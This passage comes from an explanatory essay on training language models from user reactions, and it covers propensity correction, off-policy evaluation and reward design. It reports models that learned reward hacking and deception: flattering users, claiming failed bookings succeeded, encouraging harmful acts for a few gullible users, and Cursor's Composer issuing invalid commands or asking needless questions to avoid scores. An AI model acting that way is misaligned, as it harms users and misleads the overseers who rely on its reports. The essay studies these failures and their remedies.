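which is the formula for $w$ with $y$ and $t$ exchanged. The rest of the two losses match as well, so $\ell_{\text{act}}(y,t) = \ell_{\text{like}}(t,y)$. If the acting network learned what users like and the liking network learned when they copy, the combined loss would be the same, but the developer would use the wrong network as the reward model.

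The design of ImplicitRM does little to break the tie. Both networks have the same structure and take the same numbers as input, so they differ mainly in their random starting weights. By default, the frozen model underneath is a reward model, which probably makes quality easy to detect, but both networks can detect it. Using a reward model can't explain all of the results, since ImplicitRM also beat the naive method when it used ordinary language models.

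If the networks start with similar predictions, they get similar targets and may split the copy rate evenly, each predicting about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. An even split would still raise $R^2$ in this simulation. Suppose users like half of all answers and copy half of those. A perfect naive model predicts 0.5 for liked answers and 0 for the others, for an $R^2$ of 0.50. An even split predicts $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ and 0, for an $R^2$ of 0.83. A higher $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated liking from acting.

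Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, write that recovering both factors from their product is "clearly impossible in general". They get further by assuming that each factor is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features:

$$P(\text{copy} \mid x) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta^\top x)\;\sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma^\top x)$$

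Under this assumption, the copy rates determine both sets of weights, but not which set belongs to liking. Telling them apart requires another assumption, such as that the weights for liking are larger in total. ImplicitRM's networks are more flexible than the first assumption allows, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Bekker and colleagues suggest letting the propensity depend on fewer features than the preference. A developer might assume, for example, that the chance of a user copying an answer they like depends only on the prompt. Then if users copy one answer to a prompt 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, they like the first twice as often, whatever that chance is. How often they like each answer remains unknown, but that isn't needed to form a preference pair. The assumption can also fail, for instance if only one answer has its code in a box with a copy button.

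Even if the propensities are correct, a copy may not mean approval. Someone might copy a doubtful claim to check it elsewhere. ImplicitRM sets $w$ to 1 for every copy, and later training cannot change that label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future methods allow for mistaken copies.

### When every answer is new

A search engine mostly reorders pages that it has shown before, while a language model writes a new answer each time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the example of a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, which allows $30{,}000^{100}$ possible answers, while the log contains one reaction to one of them.

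To evaluate a new model on an old model's log, IPS weights each logged reaction $r_i$ by how much more likely the new model is to give that answer:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to prompt $x_i$. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens a 5% higher probability, the weight is $1.05^{100} \approx 132$, compared with about 0.006 if each probability is 5% lower. A few answers can therefore dominate the estimate.

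The estimate is also biased if the new model gives answers that the old one never would. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that IPS in effect counts the reward of such answers as zero, however large the log is. This is especially misleading if an interruption scores −1 and everything else scores 0, because 0 is then the best possible score. Suppose a new model gives unfamiliar answers 60% of the time and users interrupt every one of them, while interruptions of its familiar answers lower its average score by another 0.1. Its true average score is −0.7, but IPS estimates −0.1.

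Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first allows only actions that the old system could have taken, which is safe but would rule out most improvements for a chatbot. The second predicts the missing rewards, as a reward model does, and its errors matter most for the least familiar answers. The third, which they found particularly effective, limits how often the new system may take unfamiliar actions. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point has a similar effect.

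Deployed systems often make the problem worse by always giving the answer they score as most likely. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that this leaves IPS without the variation it needs. They are somewhat hopeful because different answers share words, so reactions to one may help predict reactions to another. But real feedback can be too noisy for this. In one project that used machine translation logs from online shopping, the noise prevented any learning.

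Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, make use of the similarity between whole sentences. Their system learns which prompt to give a frozen language model so that users click on the text it writes. They replace the probability of an exact sentence with the probability of anything in its neighbourhood:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{sentences like } s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{sentences like } s \mid x)}$$

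The old system now only needs to have produced a similar sentence, not the same one, so the weights vary less. Kiyohara and colleagues report a fivefold increase in performance on a benchmark in which a language model writes personalised film descriptions. The method works best when similar sentences get similar reactions. "Boil it for six minutes" and "Boil it for sixteen minutes" are nearly identical as text, but someone who wants a soft yolk would react to them differently.

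### When there is nothing to compare

On a results page, a user who clicks the third result has probably skipped the first two. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so when a user copies or interrupts it, that shows nothing about what they would have done with a different answer.

Developers can sometimes show users an alternative. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a code editor extension that shows two suggested completions from different models, one above the other. Programmers accept either suggestion with its own keyboard shortcut, or they keep typing. Their choice is implicit feedback because they want the code for their own work, but it is also a direct comparison. The order is random, so neither model benefits from its position.

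This design also deals with much of the uncertainty about who acts. When suggestions arrived slowly, programmers were less likely to accept either one. In a log of single suggestions, this drop in acceptance would look like lower quality. *Copilot Arena* waits until both suggestions are ready before showing them, so a delay reduces the number of votes without favouring the faster model. But votes are scarce. In three months, 1,642 users accepted a suggestion 11,604 times, out of more than 4.5 million suggestions shown.

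A voice assistant can't play two answers at once, and few people would listen to one after the other. For a common question, such as how long to boil an egg, a developer can give different answers to random groups of users and compare the groups. Many questions are too specific for this comparison, because only one person ever asks them and hears only one answer.

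## What does a model learn to do when it is rewarded for users' reactions?

Suppose a developer solved all these problems and knew exactly how users would react to any answer. A model trained on that knowledge would get the reactions it was trained to get, but those reactions might still be a poor guide to what helps people.

Estimating approval more accurately doesn't help when users prefer a wrong answer. Suppose that, among users who believe boiled eggs keep for a month in the fridge, 60% would approve of an assistant that agreed and 40% would approve of one that told them to throw the eggs out after a week. If one approving user in ten leaves a sign of approval, the logged approval rates would be 6% and 4%. More data would reduce the random error in those rates, and propensity correction would fix them if one group left signs more often than the other. But the wrong answer would still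 have the higher rate, because more users do approve of it, and the better estimate would only make the developer more confident in that answer.

Researchers have studied this problem with several kinds of feedback, and they don't all use "explicit" and "implicit" the same way. The table sorts the main cases by whether the person meant to give a judgement.

| Case | Reaction | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
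| Meta's chatbot | Heart on a message | Explicit |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit |
| Simulated chatbot users | Simulated ratings | Explicit, but not from people |
| Cursor's coding models | Accepting a suggestion, keeping an edit, complaining in the next message | Implicit |
| Twitter, now X | Replies, reposts, likes, time spent | Mostly implicit, though a like can be a deliberate judgement |

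### More hearts, more goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold down a message and add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Adding a heart is a deliberate judgement, although *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes hearts as implicit signals.

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a message would get one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

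Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
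| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The team calculated its margins of error as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, which matters most for the smaller increase.

The gap between two helpfulness scores is more meaningful than the percentage losses the paper gives, 4% and 16%, because the zero point on this kind of scale is arbitrary. If the scores are well calibrated, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

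The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a farewell, and in another, the version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant.

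Part of this is a propensity problem. If satisfied users are more likely to add a heart when they are leaving, a developer could count each heart on a farewell as half. But the reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and reweighting hearts that users give for warmth can't make them measure accuracy. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

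The team had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or so later. But people who already enjoy the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so that link doesn't show that a model trained to get more hearts will keep more users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more public failure with explicit feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

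OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

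An extra reward can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary reward still favours the candid answer in the second row, but it no longer decides the outcome.

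OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so a model trained to please people would do well even if it served them badly. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

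### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

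The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic version that endorsed their actions, and others got one that didn't. The first group rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Nobody independently judged these conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the reassurance. But in another experiment, 804 people read disputes in which the forum had blamed the person asking, and the results were similar.

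These findings also suggest that rewarding return visits instead of thumbs-up ratings could still encourage sycophancy, because sycophantic answers may increase both. However, the study measured only whether people intended to come back, not whether they did.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this got more thumbs-ups than the baseline. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. A thumbs-up given to the draft before it was sent would not have reflected that regret.

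Training can turn a modest preference of this kind into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers make up a disproportionate share of the original model's high-reward answers. In a simplified case, a share $s$ of the original model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and each of these earns 1 point more than a candid answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy agrees with a share of

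$$\frac{s\,e^{\lambda}}{s\,e^{\lambda} + (1 - s)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the original model agrees 20% of the time, the share is 40% at $\lambda = 1$, 65% at $\lambda = 2$ and 93% at $\lambda = 4$. The users' preference is the same throughout, and only the pressure to satisfy it has changed.

### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for behaviour worse than flattery. In four settings, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with users simulated by other language models. In each round, they used only the conversations with the best and worst ratings, training the model towards the best and away from the worst.

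| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking heroin again | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | Is unsure about a harmful act, such as skipping vital medicine | To play down the risks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

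The booking customers were pleased because they didn't know about the error, and the therapy users were pleased because they got the encouragement they wanted. All these users gave feedback, so the harm didn't come from missing ratings. Recording their ratings more accurately would have taught the model the same things.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. The team therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful answers. The model could see notes about each user's character, and it learned to behave badly with that 2% and well with nearly everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a user named Mateo wrote the same message about losing his temper with his staff and wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that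 other people were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy:

- **Mixing in safety training.** Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The model did score better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Removing harmful conversations.** GPT-4o-mini screened the training data, which often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about reservations and began talking users out of them. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model suggested trying a shorter film first and didn't mention the error.

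The standard tests would also have missed the targeted behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the trained model scored about the same as the original because nothing in the test questions identified the user as one of the 2%.

The experiments used simulated users designed to reward harmful answers, so they can't show how many real people would do the same. They do show that a model can learn from these users even if they are uncommon, provided it can recognise them.

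### Accepted code and avoided tasks

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on implicit feedback. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

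$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's size.

Cursor releases a new model to users, collects their reactions for an hour and a half to two hours, trains on them, and repeats the cycle. This avoids having to judge a new model from an old model's log. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If it had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main gain was that programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. Acceptance doesn't show that the code was correct, since people can accept a mistake without noticing it.

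Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing new versions as often as every five hours. In live tests of an improved Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and that of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures rely on the same kind of user reactions as the training, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check.

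Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained them. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Trying scores −0.6 on average, while issuing an invalid command scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

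The other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code that the agent hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A score of zero for doing nothing was meant to prevent unwanted suggestions in Tab, but in Composer it let the agent avoid its work. Meta's reward for hearts, by contrast, roughly halved questions.

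Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is harder when the users are real, because people who are trying to get something done will notice it. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing code, but less convincing for flattery, which users may enjoy, or for a bug that nobody discovers for months. Cursor reports that large-scale training on artificial coding tasks can also cause reward gaming, even though the reward comes from automatic tests rather than human feedback.

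### What people do and what they want

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could misjudge what they want by learning from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted the bowl taken away, whereas a guest who finished a bowl of salad would probably welcome more.

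Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a thoughtful part, and treats the thoughtful part's preferences as the real ones. The user sees one item after another. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the thoughtful part can still benefit from more. Separately, there is a probability $p$ that the item appeals to the impulsive part, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding. If the user takes part at all, the average number of items they see is

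$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term counts the items the user benefits from, and the second counts those they see only because they couldn't stop. If each useful item is worth $v$ and the time for any item could have been worth $W$ elsewhere, the user's net benefit is

$$U = \frac{v}{1-q} - W L$$

Here are some examples with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Average session | Net benefit |
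|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with no impulsive pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| The same, with some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| The same, with a strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| The same, with a very strong pull | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items | −4 |
| More useful, with no pull | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |

Sessions of 9 and 10 items look almost the same in a log, but one leaves the user ten times better off than the other. In the fourth row, a user who can foresee the outcome won't start a session. A company that kept increasing the pull would see sessions grow longer until people suddenly quit.

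Evidence from social media supports the distinction between behaviour and considered preference, but the gap isn't large everywhere. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, based on predicted engagement, and the other held the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

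Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users' behaviour was therefore a tolerable guide to what they wanted in general, but a poor one when the content provoked them.

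Some reactions also reflect users' values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted did not (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies hardly matched Republicans' values and had a slight negative correlation with Democrats', perhaps because people reply to argue. In the weights X has published, a predicted reply has counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

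Only about 65 of the study's 961 usable reactions (6.8%) were replies, so the evidence about replies is thin. Still, a follow-up message to a chatbot resembles a reply more than a like, so a developer who rewards long conversations may be rewarding arguments.

Asking people what they want has problems of its own. Economists often trust behaviour more, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may depend on what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Participants in the Twitter study may also have grown tired of rating about 20 tweets. Considered preferences can be partisan too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by people's stated wishes, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

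### What a penalty for barge-ins could teach

Meta's and Cursor's experiments did not involve speech, so applying their results to interruptions is an inference. Suppose a developer subtracts a point from a voice assistant's reward whenever a user interrupts it. The assistant could reduce its penalties by giving better answers, but also in several other ways.

**It could say less.** The penalty favours short answers unless the developer counts interruptions per second of listening.

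**The model could learn to agree with users more.** Suppose it loses one point per interruption, and users ask about boiled eggs that are too old to eat. If 30% of users interrupt when the model says the eggs are too old, and 10% interrupt when it says they're fine, the honest answer loses 0.3 points on average and the dangerous one loses 0.1. Adjusting for length or false alarms wouldn't close this gap, because the extra interruptions are real objections to a correct answer.

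**The assistant could become hard to interrupt.** If the log records an interruption only when the assistant stops talking, an assistant that talks over everyone will have no interruptions on record, much as Composer avoided failures by issuing broken commands. Measuring overlapping speech would prevent this, but the assistant could still run its sentences together, leaving users no pause in which to speak.

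**The model could learn to avoid interruptions by pausing for replies.** If it stops every few seconds to ask "Shall I go on?", users have little to interrupt. They would have to say "yes" four times to learn how long to boil an egg, but the conversation would look smooth in the log.

Voice could also make it easier to target particular people. Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests in which half of the simulated users rewarded harm. They found signs that a model can learn to identify those users from subtle differences in their first messages or, when the conversations start alike, from a second exchange. A voice assistant also has data on how someone speaks and reacts to being contradicted. It might learn to agree only with people who interrupt corrections, which would barely change the averages across all users.

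### Remedies and the evidence for them

Combining a reward for users' reactions with other rewards helps if the others are strong enough. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, Meta's model gained hearts and didn't fall into repeating goodbyes, though "bye" still became nearly three times as common. But adding a reward can weaken one that was working, as OpenAI's experience shows. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, counting hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness. Charm then couldn't make up for an unhelpful answer.

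*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a stricter limit. Among models no more sycophantic than the original, the method selects the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. This requires a reliable measure of sycophancy, and any sycophancy in the original model can remain.

Another remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) approximates this by simulating what happens next and showing the outcome to the person or model giving the rating. In three kinds of consultancy task and in experiments with people, training on these later ratings left users better off than training on immediate ones, while satisfaction stayed high. The method should work well against false booking confirmations, because a simulated customer would arrive at the restaurant and find no table. However, it depends on how well the simulation predicts events, and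 *RLHS* acknowledges that long chains of cause and effect will need something more adaptive.

Developers can also wait and ask real users, as some social media platforms do when they begin a session by asking about the previous one. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that predictions of users' survey answers about individual posts were linked to long-term retention. Whether this link held depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention, and there was no clear public evidence for it. Retention is also a doubtful measure of success for an assistant if flattery brings people back.

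The most direct safeguard is a set of explicit judgements that developers never use for training. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when live tests looked good. Sycophancy tests need to cover the topics where it occurs. An Anthropic analysis from 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

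The developer of a voice assistant could pick conversations at random, including ones where the user interrupted and ones where they didn't, and ask the users a day later whether the answer had helped. Experts would still have to check the facts, because someone who ate the old eggs and didn't get ill might report that the advice was good.
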